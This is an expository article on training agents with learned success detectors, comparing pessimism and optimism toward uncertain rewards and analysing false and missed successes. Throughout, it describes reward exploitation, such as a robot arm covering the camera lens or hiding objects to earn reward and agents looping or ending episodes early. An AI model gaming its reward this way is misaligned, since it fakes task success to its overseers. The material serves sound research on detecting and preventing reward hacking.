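# Pessimism against reward exploitation and optimism for exploration in agents trained on learned success signals

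## How does an agent learn from a success detector?

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In the textbook case, a person writes the rule that produces the reward. For many practical tasks nobody knows how to write such a rule, so the reward comes from a success detector, a learned model that outputs the probability that a given situation counts as a success. Success detectors make mistakes, especially in situations unlike those in their training data. Researchers who study exploration have tended to encourage agents to seek out such situations, while those who study errors in learned rewards have tended to steer agents away from them.

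In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) set a simulated robot arm the task of opening a cabinet door. The arm must learn the movement by practice, and ten images of the open door specify the goal at the start. The door starts shut or up to 15 degrees ajar, and the arm must bring it to 45 degrees. Its only observation is a colour image, 48 pixels square.

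### States, policies and rewards

At each moment the arm is in some state s. In a simulator the state could be a list of joint angles together with the angle of the door; for an arm that works from a camera, the image has to do duty as the state. The arm takes an action a, say a small movement of the gripper, and the world passes to a new state according to dynamics that the arm does not know beforehand. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. After each step the arm receives a reward r, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, with later rewards usually counting for less:

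return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) follows the standard definition of the aim, which is to find a policy that maximizes expected return. This definition doesn't specify where the reward comes from or whether it is any good, so a policy that earns a high return from a mistaken reward has formally solved the problem.

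### Why photographs and not a formula

A hand-written reward for the door would need the door's angle, which is hard to read from a camera image. Some engineers have attached an accelerometer to the door, but then every new task needs new instruments, and the arm can learn only where someone has installed them. Hand-written rewards also go wrong in ways their designers did not foresee. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) cites the textbook example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt and can earn that reward indefinitely by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

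Demonstrations also avoid the problem, but a person must know how to do the task and move the arm through all of it, by hand or by remote control. Success examples are states, supplied by a person, in which the task is already done. They require much less, because the person only has to show the outcome, not how to reach it. A set of examples can also express a condition that no single target image could, such as that the door counts as open whether the gripper ends up above or below the handle.

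A single training run produces tens or hundreds of thousands of states, as Singh and colleagues point out. That is too many for a person to judge, so a model has to judge whether the arm has succeeded. Recent systems increasingly use a vision-language model, a general-purpose model trained on images and text, which receives the instruction and a recording of the attempt and returns a verdict. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) observe in *FailBench* that developers typically treat the verdict as the truth, including when they use it as a reward.

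The simplest way to build a detector for the door is to train a classifier to separate images of the open door from images of failures, and then keep the classifier fixed. The usual reward is the logarithm of its output, log p(success | s), which is 0 at a probability of 1, about −0.7 at 0.5 and about −4.6 at 0.01. The logarithm is useful because it often rises gradually as the arm nears the goal, and so rewards partial progress.

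A fixed classifier can reward failures that its training images don't cover. Suppose none of the failure images shows the gripper held against the lens. The classifier's score for that view then depends on how the network happens to generalise. If the score is high, the arm will eventually reach that view, and training will reinforce whatever movement produced it. This is reward exploitation, in which a policy earns learned reward through the detector's errors. Ruling it out would require a set of failures covering the entire state space, which nobody can collect in advance.

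### The VICE loop

In Variational Inverse Control with Events (VICE), the method of Fu and colleagues, the arm collects the failures itself. Its basic steps, as *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) restates them, are as follows.

1. A person supplies the success examples. The policy and the classifier start out untrained.
2. The arm runs its current policy for a number of attempts and records the states it passes through.
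3. The algorithm labels every one of these states a failure, whatever happened in it.
4. The algorithm retrains the classifier to tell the success examples from these failures, drawing equal numbers from each side.
5. Each state the arm visits now earns the reward log p(success | s), and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards a higher return.
6. The loop returns to step 2 with the new policy.

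In the first round the arm moves erratically, and the failures are nearly all pictures of a shut door. The classifier learns to give shut doors a low score. If the policy then drifts towards holding the gripper against the lens, pictures of that view join the failures in the next round, the classifier lowers its score, and the trick no longer earns a high reward. Training failures drawn from states the current policy visits are called on-policy negatives. Later versions also keep older negatives. Singh and colleagues draw their failures from a store of all the arm's past experience, and Li and colleagues keep adding to a growing set.

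The word "event" in the method's name refers to success itself, which Fu and colleagues treat as something that happens, or fails to happen, at each time step with some probability. Adding up log p(success | s) over an attempt gives the log-probability that the event happens at every step. That suits balancing a pole but is more than a door requires, since the door need only come open once. For such tasks they derive a different rule for the value of an action, where e = 1 stands for success now, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the log-probability of success from there on:

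Q(s, a) = log( p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) · E[exp V(s′)] ).

In words, either the arm succeeds now, or it does not and may still succeed later. Both versions need only the estimated probability of the event, so the arm does not have to observe whether it took place. Fu and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage, because in the real world there is no signal that a room is clean or a door is open. But it also means that the calculation never uses the true outcome, such as whether the door actually opened.

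### Why the arm's own states serve as failures

One practical reason to use the arm's own states is that the classifier's errors do harm in the states the policy visits. Training drives the policy towards high scores, whether or not they are correct, so errors in the states it visits are the most urgent to correct.

The other reason is mathematical. Fu and colleagues set out to fit a probability model to the success examples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the examples most probable. One part of the gradient raises the model's probability on the success examples, and the other lowers it on samples drawn from the model itself. Since drawing these samples directly is hard, the method trains the policy to produce them. On this derivation, the policy's own states are the correct negatives, as Li and colleagues put it, and any others would be a substitute.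 The argument is only approximate, because the derivation ignores how the distribution of visited states shifts as the policy changes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this makes their negatives biased.

VICE works like a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each trains against the other. In VICE the policy is the generator, the classifier is the discriminator, and the photographs of open doors are the real images. Unlike an image generator, which creates images directly, the policy has to move the arm to open the door.

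The comparison brings out something easily missed about the classifier's output. Write d₊(s) for how common a state is among the success examples and d₋(s) for how common it is among the failures. With balanced classes and ample data, the best possible classifier outputs

d₊(s) / (d₊(s) + d₋(s)).

This is a ratio of frequencies, which matches the probability of an open door only by coincidence. If the arm learns the task so well that its states match the photographs, the output settles at one half, even though the door is wide open. The original VICE corrects for this by giving the classifier the form D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s)), where π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. Its reward, log D − log(1 − D), then equals log p_θ(s, a) − log π(a | s). The first term favours likely success, and the second favours varied behaviour. This form requires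 each success example to include an action, which a photograph lacks, so Singh and colleagues sample one from the current policy for each photograph.

The ratio is zero where the arm has been but the view resembles no photograph. A classifier trained by maximum likelihood can push the reward so low everywhere the arm has been that no direction looks better than another. The ratio is 0/0 for views that the arm has not reached and the photographs do not show, so the data do not determine the classifier's output there.

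### False successes and missed successes

A false success, or false positive, is a state that the detector scores as a success although the task is not done, such as the gripper against the lens. A missed success, or false negative, is a state that the detector scores as a failure although the task is done. For example, the detector might miss that a door is open, perhaps because evening light has changed the colours. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe the damage each error can do. The agent exploits a learned reward where it is too high, and has little to learn from if the reward is too low everywhere.

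The rule VICE uses to prevent false successes can also cause it to miss real ones. Step 3 labels every visited state a failure, which is harmless while the arm is incompetent, but more of these labels are wrong as the arm improves. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse the same problem in a close relative of VICE, in which the classifier separates the agent's attempts from an expert's demonstrations. Once the agent succeeds regularly, its attempts look like the expert's, and the classifier can tell them apart only by incidental features. For the door, this might be the shadow of whoever took the photographs, in which case real successes without the shadow would score as failures.

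Xu and Denil conclude that the agent's states are an unlabelled mixture and that the training procedure should treat them as one. If a fraction η of the mixture consists of successes, one can recover the classifier's average loss on the failures without ever identifying them:

(1 − η) · loss on failures = loss on the mixture − η · loss on success examples,

where each loss is the penalty for not answering "failure". This is neat, but somebody has to supply η, and a learning arm changes it.

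### Measures of uncertainty

A detector's output alone does not show how far to trust it. A score of one half may come from a familiar but ambiguous view, or from a view unlike any in the detector's training data. Researchers use several measures to identify unfamiliar views.

The oldest exploration method is to count visits. If n(s) is the number of times the robot arm has visited state s, adding a bonus of 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s) to the ordinary reward encourages the arm to visit states it has rarely seen. After a hundred visits, the first bonus has shrunk to 0.01 and the second to 0.1. Counting fails with camera images because no two are identical, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. Pseudo-counts solve this by estimating how often the arm has seen similar images.

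An ensemble is a set of models, say five success detectors, that start from different random weights and train on the same task. They should give similar outputs on views that are well represented in the data. On other views they extrapolate differently, so the variance of their outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty. Using five detectors takes about five times as much computing as using one.

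Random network distillation, introduced by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, needs only two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each image into a short list of meaningless numbers. The second trains on the images the arm has seen to predict those numbers. Its squared error, ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖², tends to be small for images like the ones it has trained on and large for others. The numbers to be predicted are always the same for a given image. If a network instead had to predict the next camera image, it would never learn to predict static on a television, and an agent given a bonus for prediction error would keep watching the static. Burda and colleagues also connect the method to ensembles, since under certain assumptions its error estimates the variance of an ensemble trained to output zero everywhere.

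Counts and random network distillation measure how new a state is, while an ensemble measures how much its detectors disagree about success. When the arm first moves to an empty corner of the table, the view is new, but all five detectors may correctly classify it as a failure.

### The conflict

So far the arm has been able to keep practising. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm must instead learn a policy from a fixed dataset, without any new interaction during training. Because new attempts can't correct an overestimate, some methods are pessimistic by design and learn a value below the true one, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes.

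Suppose the practising arm pushes the door all the way round until it rests flat against the neighbouring cabinet. None of the photographs or recorded failures shows this position. The detector gives a 50% chance of success, the ensemble members disagree, and the random-network error is high. The door may be properly open in a way the photographer did not think of, or the camera may have lost sight of it, which would make the score worthless. An optimistic agent scores the state above the estimate and tries it again, while a pessimistic agent scores it below the estimate and avoids it. Both can use the same measure of uncertainty, added to the estimate for optimism and subtracted for pessimism. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses a refined version of the random-network error for both purposes.

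Pessimism may keep the arm from returning to a solution it has already found if the door really is open, while optimism rewards it for repeating a mistake if the door is not. The arm can't learn which is true by staying away, and going back may not settle it either, because the VICE loop adds the new image to the failure examples whether or not the door is open.

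## Why does the same uncertainty call for both a bonus and a penalty?

Suppose the arm can finish an attempt in one of three states. State A is a familiar view of the door at about 45 degrees. The camera cannot distinguish 44 degrees from 46, and about 30% of such views are real successes. States B and C are new. In B, the gripper covers the lens and the door is shut. In C, the door lies flat against the next cabinet and the task is done. The detector has no data on either state and gives both the same numbers.

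An agent can take uncertainty into account by adjusting the estimate:

adjusted reward = estimate ± k · uncertainty.

Here k sets how much the uncertainty counts. With k = 1 the scores are as follows.

| State | Estimate | Uncertainty | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| B (false success) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C (real success) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

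The optimistic agent goes to B or C. The pessimistic agent stays at A, but only by a small margin, and it would also leave if k were below about 0.87. An agent that ignored uncertainty would leave too, since 0.50 is more than 0.30. The bonus changes the decision only when the uncertain state has the lower estimate. For example, if B and C had estimates of 0.10 and the same uncertainty, the bonus would raise their scores to 0.35, which is still above A's score.

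Whether the trip was worthwhile depends on what the agent learns from it. Suppose B and C are equally likely and the arm sees the true outcome after one attempt. If it reached C, it can succeed on every later attempt. If it reached B, it goes back to A and succeeds 30% of the time. Its average success rate over later attempts is therefore 65%, compared with 30% for a pessimistic agent, which stays at A. If the arm reaches B but doesn't see the true outcome, it may keep returning to a shut door for as long as the score stays high. Changing the sign or k can't separate B from C, because every number in the formula is the same for both.

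### A closed form for the bonus and the penalty

The rule above is simple but arbitrary. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a bonus and a penalty from a full distribution over the possible rewards. They consider fine-tuning a language model, where the policy receives a reward r for each response and a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for drifting from a reference policy. If r is known, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. They ask which single number should replace r when it is uncertain.

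The optimistic answer takes four steps.

1. Call a response "optimal" with probability exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the largest possible one is 0.
2. Average this probability over the possible values of r, which gives E[exp(r/β)].
3. By Bayes' rule, the best policy now multiplies each reference probability by that average.
4. Set the average equal to exp(r̃/β) and solve for r̃, the effective reward.

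For the pessimistic answer, Hahami and colleagues imagine an opponent who may replace the believed distribution of rewards with a worse one. The opponent pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old. To make the expected reward plus this payment as small as possible, the opponent multiplies the probability of each value r by exp(−r/β) and rescales. Substituting that back gives the second formula:

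optimistic: r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)]

pessimistic: r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

For B and C, the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With β = 0.5, the optimistic reward is 0.5 · log((1 + e²)/2), or about 0.72, and the pessimistic reward is about 0.28. In the pessimistic case, the opponent lowers the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.12, which reduces the expected reward to 0.12, and incurs a penalty of 0.16 that is added to it to give 0.28.

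These values are close to the 0.75 and 0.25 in the first table. For a reward with mean μ and variance σ², both formulas expand to μ ± σ²/(2β) plus terms that are smaller when β is large. A reward equally likely to be 0 or 1 has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. When β = 0.5, 1/(2β) is 1, so the first two terms give 0.5 ± 0.25, the same as the simple rule with k = 1. If the rewards are normally distributed, the smaller terms are zero and the rule is exact.

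| β | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Simple rule, μ ± σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.525 and 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.283 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 1.75 and −0.75 |

As β grows, both formulas approach the mean, 0.5, and uncertainty stops mattering. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimistic reward approaches the best possible value, 1, and the pessimistic reward approaches the worst, 0. With an ensemble, the pessimistic limit is the lowest score any member gives. Researchers also use this minimum with reward models for language models. The simple rule fails at small β because it produces rewards that no member could give.

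The bonus and the penalty are equal here only because success and failure are equally likely. If the chance of success is 0.1 and β is still 0.5, the bonus is about 0.15 and the penalty about 0.05. If the chance is 0.9, the bonus is about 0.05 and the penalty about 0.15. The pessimistic formula therefore subtracts the most from states that the detector scores as probable but not certain successes, and reward exploitation is likely to lead the agent to those same states.

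Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic formula to prevent reward exploitation, but their paper is theoretical and they train no policy with it. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, reached the optimistic formula by studying exploration. His agent values an uncertain payoff X at τ log E[exp(X/τ)], where τ is positive and corresponds to β. He proves that the agent's total loss, compared with always following the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step tends to zero. However, his agent receives real rewards as it acts, so one visit to B would correct its estimate. The guarantee doesn't cover an arm that receives only the detector's score, because that arm gets no such correction.

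### Uncertainty that more data does not remove

O'Donoghue illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a biased coin. After many flips, an observer has a precise estimate of the probability of heads, but the next flip is still random. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, such as sensor noise, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) notes that even infinite data would not reduce it.

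State A contains both kinds of uncertainty. Whether a particular view of the door at 45 degrees is a success is nearly random, with a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while the uncertainty about the 30% rate is only 0.02. If a designer mistakenly used 0.21 in the bonus, State A would score 0.51 instead of 0.32, and more visits would not lower the score. The bonus is meant to reward gathering information, but here the agent would keep collecting it forever and learn nothing. A television showing static traps a curious agent in the same way. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* adds a variant in which the agent can produce the noise itself by pressing a button on a remote control.

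Penalizing noise is also a mistake, though a less dramatic one. It could lead an agent to choose an action that succeeds 30% of the time over one known to succeed 50% of the time, even though both estimates are correct.

Some methods try to measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. *OVD-Explorer* (2023) uses two models, each of which predicts a range of possible returns. Disagreement between the models measures the epistemic part, and the spread that remains after averaging their predictions measures the aleatoric part. For example, suppose each model predicts two equally likely returns. If both predict 0 and 1, the epistemic variance is 0 and the aleatoric variance is 0.25. If one predicts 0 and 0 while the other predicts 1 and 1, the epistemic variance is 0.25 and the aleatoric variance is 0. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*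 (2021) instead estimates the noise and subtracts it from the prediction error, so that the agent gets a bonus only for what it could still learn.

Ensemble variance is a rough estimate of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members it has a relative error of about 71%, and they warn that the variance term helps only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty.

The doubt about B and C is epistemic, since checking the cabinet would resolve it. But visiting either state doesn't include that check. In the VICE loop, every visit adds another failure label, so the ensemble members' scores will tend to converge on a low value for both B and C. The measured uncertainty falls in both cases, but the low score is wrong for C.

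### Optimism and pessimism from a constant

An agent can also be optimistic or pessimistic without measuring uncertainty. Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. If the rewards never stop, adding a constant b to every reward raises every true value by b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The ranking of the actions stays the same, so in theory the agent's choices don't change.

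*Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant b to every reward changes learning considerably, because a neural network's estimates start near zero. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and b = +1, every true value rises by 100. The estimates for actions the agent has tried climb towards 100 while those for untried actions stay near zero, so the agent is conservative and keeps to the actions it knows. If b = −1, the estimates for tried actions fall towards −100, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. In effect, the shift changes the starting estimates by −b/(1 − γ).

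An older precedent for this idea is *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993), which studied an agent that starts with all values at zero and receives −1 for every action. In a world of n states where each action always has the same result, the number of steps the agent needs to reach a goal grows at worst with n³. Koenig and Simmons note in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996) that earlier work had concluded that simple learners of this kind could need exponentially many steps.

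Sun and colleagues tested the shift in three settings.

- **Offline learning.** They added constants to the rewards in recorded data for simulated walking robots and ran two existing algorithms, BCQ and CQL. A positive constant improved learning in all the experiments they report, and a negative one impeded it. The size mattered, however. According to the version with appendices, *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), a shift of +8 was good enough in most tasks, but one task needed +1 and another did better with +50.
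- **Continuous control.** They trained three value networks on the same experience with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random to guide the policy. This beat the standard algorithm, TD3, in all five environments.
- **Exploration with rare rewards.** In a task with a car on a hill and four navigation tasks, a shift of −0.5 helped. The usual random-network bonus did worse than no bonus at all. After the authors subtracted a constant that kept it below zero, it did better than no bonus.

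The last result is surprising because a bonus meant to encourage exploration discouraged it. Sun and colleagues explain that the bonus starts close to 1 everywhere, so it acts as a positive shift. The agent also must reach a new state to collect the bonus there, whereas a negative shift makes untried actions attractive before it tries them.

Sun and colleagues tested only tasks without randomness, so that noise would not confound the results, and they concede that no theory determines how large the constant should be. A very large negative shift slowed learning because the agent spent too much time exploring.

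### p or log p as the reward

Sun and colleagues used tasks with known rewards, so applying their result to a success detector is an inference. A designer can reward the arm with the detector's probability p or with log p. Since p is never negative, it should act like a positive shift in the reward. If the arm finds state A, where p = 0.30, early and can stay there, the estimate for staying rises towards 0.30/0.01 = 30 at γ = 0.99, while estimates for untried actions remain near zero. With log p, which is never positive, the estimate for staying at A falls towards −120, and untried actions, still near zero, look as good as permanent, certain success. Rewarding log p should therefore make the arm somewhat optimistic about untried actions, and rewarding p should make it somewhat pessimistic, even though both rank single states in the same order.

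This argument calls for caution, partly because the two rewards differ by more than a constant. Going from p = 0.001 to p = 0.01 adds only 0.009 to p but 2.3 to log p. The argument also assumes that the network's output stays near zero for untried actions. Sun and colleagues call a version of this assumption mild, but a network that has learned values around −120 everywhere may well extend them to actions the arm has never tried. Finally, the optimism applies only to what the arm hasn't tried, and once it has visited B or C, the value it learns there depends on the detector's score instead.

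The logarithm also affects how an ensemble's scores combine. Suppose two detectors give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging the probabilities and then taking the logarithm gives log 0.5, while averaging the logarithms gives log 0.3. The value log 0.5 is what the optimistic closed form gives with r = log p and β = 1, and the pessimistic form with the same settings gives log 0.18. A designer who averages the probabilities first has made a mildly optimistic choice, perhaps without noticing.

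### When an episode can end early

All of this changes if the arm's behaviour affects how long an attempt lasts. Suppose an attempt stops as soon as the door is open. With p as the reward, opening the door earns 1, while waiting at A earns 0.30 per step and overtakes it after four steps, so the arm does better by not finishing. With log p, waiting earns about −1.2 per step, so the arm has an incentive to finish quickly. But if hitting a safety stop also ends the attempt, that may be the quickest way to stop the negative rewards. An uncertainty penalty at every step likewise adds to the incentive to end early, and a bonus adds to the incentive to linger. These problems don't arise if every attempt runs for a fixed number of steps.

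Researchers have observed both effects in adversarial imitation learning, a relative of VICE in which a classifier, D, compares the agent with an expert. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive. They replaced the classifier with a constant output of 0.5 and trained a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. The robot reached about a third of the expert's performance without any demonstrations, because it collected reward for as long as it stayed upright.

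Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, showed that an agent can get more reward by looping just short of the goal than by finishing. With a perfect classifier that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing otherwise, this happens whenever the discount factor γ is at least 0.618, and practical values are close to 1. They also tested the reward log D in small grid worlds. In one, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. Agents trained on log D settled on poor policies in tasks like this. In simpler tasks, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, agents learned to reach it even with D fixed at 0.5. A high success rate under log D is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned anything about the task.

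The two groups disagree about the remedy. Kostrikov and colleagues learn a separate reward for the time after an episode ends, so that ending no longer counts as zero by default. Jena and colleagues object that this may not distinguish a good ending from a bad one, and prefer the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. In their tests, each averaged over three runs, this reward did better when an episode could end in several ways. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour at the start of training, so this reward is mostly negative and the agent again learns to end the episode early.

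## Which does more harm, a false success or a missed one?

The choice between optimism and pessimism depends partly on which of the detector's mistakes does more harm. Early experiments with artificial errors found that false successes do far more damage than missed ones. This still largely holds for agents that rarely succeed or that can reproduce the detector's mistakes at will. But once an agent succeeds often, missed successes can stop it from improving or even undo what it has learned.

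### Rewards flipped at random

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested the two errors separately. Their agent controls a robot arm that must move its gripper to a goal point in three-dimensional space. It observes the gripper's position and chooses the next movement. The true reward is positive when the gripper is within a small distance of the goal and negative otherwise. The experiment corrupted this reward in two ways:

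- To simulate false successes, it turned each negative reward into a positive one with a fixed probability and left the positive rewards alone.
- To simulate missed successes, it turned each positive reward into a negative one with a fixed probability and left the negative rewards alone.

The learning algorithm was DDPG, which trains one network to estimate the return of each action and another to choose actions with high estimates. Lin and colleagues combined it with goal relabelling, which treats the place the gripper reached in a recorded attempt as if it had been the goal, so even a failed attempt yields examples of success.

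They compared learning curves at different flip rates and found that the agent still learned the task with "a very large false negative rate", but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false successes rose. Their explanation is that a false success keeps drawing the agent back to a state that doesn't accomplish the task. After a missed success, the agent can still earn rewards in other successful states, so it can learn the task, though perhaps more slowly and less well.

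This small experiment used one easy task and two random seeds. Goal relabelling may also have made missed successes look less harmful than they are, because it produces so many examples of success that the agent can lose half of them and still learn. A robot arm that opens a door once in a thousand attempts needs every success to be counted.

### Rare successes and common failures

Simple counting explains much of the result. Suppose the arm visits 10,000 states and 100 of them are successes. A detector that recognises every success but also rewards 5% of the failures gives 100 correct rewards and 495 false ones, so only about 17% of the rewarded states are real successes. A detector that misses 5% of the successes and never rewards a failure gives 95 rewards, all of them correct.

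The difference comes from how rare success is. The next table repeats the calculation for agents of increasing skill.

| Successes among visited states | False successes among rewarded states, if the detector rewards 5% of failures | Real successes among unrewarded states, if the detector misses 5% of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 31% |
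| 99% | 0.05% | 83% |

Most of a beginner's rewards are mistakes, while an expert's are nearly all correct. But most of the expert's unrewarded states are successes that the detector missed, so the agent gets little help finding its few remaining failures. Experiments that start from an untrained policy spend much of their time in the top rows, where false successes matter more.

### The same average, more noise

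Another calculation seems to contradict this one. Call the share of failures that the detector rewards its false-positive rate, and the share of successes that it rewards its true-positive rate. Let R be 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure. If the errors are random and independent, a failure earns the false-positive rate on average and a success earns the true-positive rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) combines the two cases in one line:

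expected reward = false-positive rate + J · R, where J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

J measures how much of the difference between success and failure remains in the signal despite its errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model of language-model training, accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive. If J is zero, the policy only drifts, and if J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero.

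Both detectors in the counting example have a J of 0.95 (1 − 0.05 and 0.95 − 0). With unlimited data, the two errors would be equally harmless, because better policies would still earn more on average. But the detectors differ in how noisy their rewards are. Suppose the current policy succeeds in 1% of attempts and a small change would raise that to 2%. The table below gives the number of attempts each policy needs, with one reward per attempt, before the expected difference in average reward is twice its standard error.

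| Detector | J | Attempts per policy |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 1,180 |
| Misses 5% of successes | 0.95 | 1,240 |
| Rewards 5% of failures | 0.95 | 5,330 |
| Misses 50% of successes | 0.5 | 2,380 |
| Rewards 50% of failures | 0.5 | 80,000 |

Missing half of the successes about doubles the data needed, while rewarding half of the failures multiplies it by nearly 70. This fits the pattern Lin and colleagues found. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proves that if the designer knows the error rates, subtracting the false-positive rate from each reward and dividing by J makes the average correct again. But that only shifts and rescales the rewards, so the arm would still need as many attempts to tell the two policies apart.

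### Errors that a policy can seek out

The formula for J assumes that every failure is equally likely to be rewarded, whatever the policy does. Real detectors make mistakes on particular views, and training can change how often the arm produces those views.

Suppose the gripper covers the lens in 1% of the arm's failures. The detector always rewards that view, never rewards any other failure, and recognises 95% of open doors. Its false-positive rate is 1% and its J is 0.94, an excellent score on these failures. But covering the lens is easy, and a policy that learns to do it every time gets a reward of 1 per attempt, while one that opens the door every time averages 0.95. On the lens-covering policy's failures, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is −0.05. More data would make the problem worse, because the arm would learn more reliably that covering the lens brings more reward.

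Xu and Denil observed policies of this kind. In one of their simulated tasks, an arm meant to stack two cubes learned to hide all the objects from the camera. In another, the learned reward stayed high after the arm dropped an object, because the gripper was out of view. A simulated walker stood still in a walking pose.

When a detector systematically misses one kind of success, the agent can usually still learn from others. If the detector fails to recognise open doors in evening light, the arm can still learn from the ones it opens by day. In language-model training, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. However, a checker that rejects every answer in a subject leaves the model nothing to learn from in that subject.

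In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested learned visual rewards on agents in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft and a grid world. The reward measured how closely a model's representation of the agent's behaviour matched its representation of an instruction. It stayed high when the researchers negated the instruction, cut out half of the behaviour or reversed the order of two steps. Agents trained with such rewards often did worse than agents that received only an exploration bonus. When the researchers simulated detectors with just one type of error, false successes lowered the final score more than missed ones.

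Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why false successes do more harm. They treat the detector's reward as an estimate of future return and use an existing bound on how far an agent can fall short of the best policy. False successes raise the bound because they make the estimate too high, while missed successes leave it unchanged. A higher bound allows a larger loss but doesn't show that one will occur. Their agents also received the true reward whenever they reached the final goal, so a missed success only deprived them of a hint along the way. If a robot arm's only reward came from the detector, a missed success could remove the only sign that it had opened the door.

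### Real successes labelled as failures

The errors in the experiments so far were fixed or random, but under the VICE labelling rule, the detector can miss more successes as the policy improves.

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent that moves blocks in a grid world to follow instructions such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The method, AGILE, trains a detector on instructions paired with examples of success, and treats states from the agent's attempts as failures. The agent receives a reward of 1 in any state that the detector scores above 0.5. As more states with correctly placed blocks are labelled as failures, the detector becomes less accurate, and the policy then gets worse.

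Their remedy is to rank the agent's states by the detector's score and discard the highest-scoring ones before retraining. Keeping only the lowest-scoring 25% as failures worked best, and the agent reached a 99.5% success rate. With larger shares, training was faster at first, but performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. Keeping so few states is reasonable because an agent that completes the task by step 7 of a 30-step episode, and keeps it completed, spends 77% of the episode in successful states.

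This filter uses only the detector's score, so it can't distinguish a real success from a false one. If the gripper covers the lens and the detector scores that view highly, AGILE discards the example that would have corrected the mistake. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that keeping too few states may remove the most informative failures. Discarding a state also leaves its status unresolved, because the detector isn't trained on it as either a success or a failure.

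Żołna and colleagues measured how much the wrong labels harm their imitation-learning agents, which follow instructions in another grid world. In a diagnostic version, the researchers used the true outcome to remove successful attempts from the classifier's failure examples. The agents never received the true outcome as a reward, so any improvement had to come from cleaner labels.

They also tested a method that needs no true outcomes. It pairs each of the agent's attempts with a different, randomly chosen instruction. An attempt that correctly fetched a yellow key is very likely a failure at fetching a blue ball, so it makes a safe negative example. A second classifier learns to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. The table gives success rates when using a sixty-fourth of the demonstrations that simple imitation needs to solve each task.

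| Task | All attempts labelled failures | True successes removed | Attempts paired with wrong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

Missed successes alone caused these large effects, although the effects shrink when demonstrations are plentiful. With the full set of demonstrations, removing the true successes only raised the rate on the first task from 98.7% to 99.7%.

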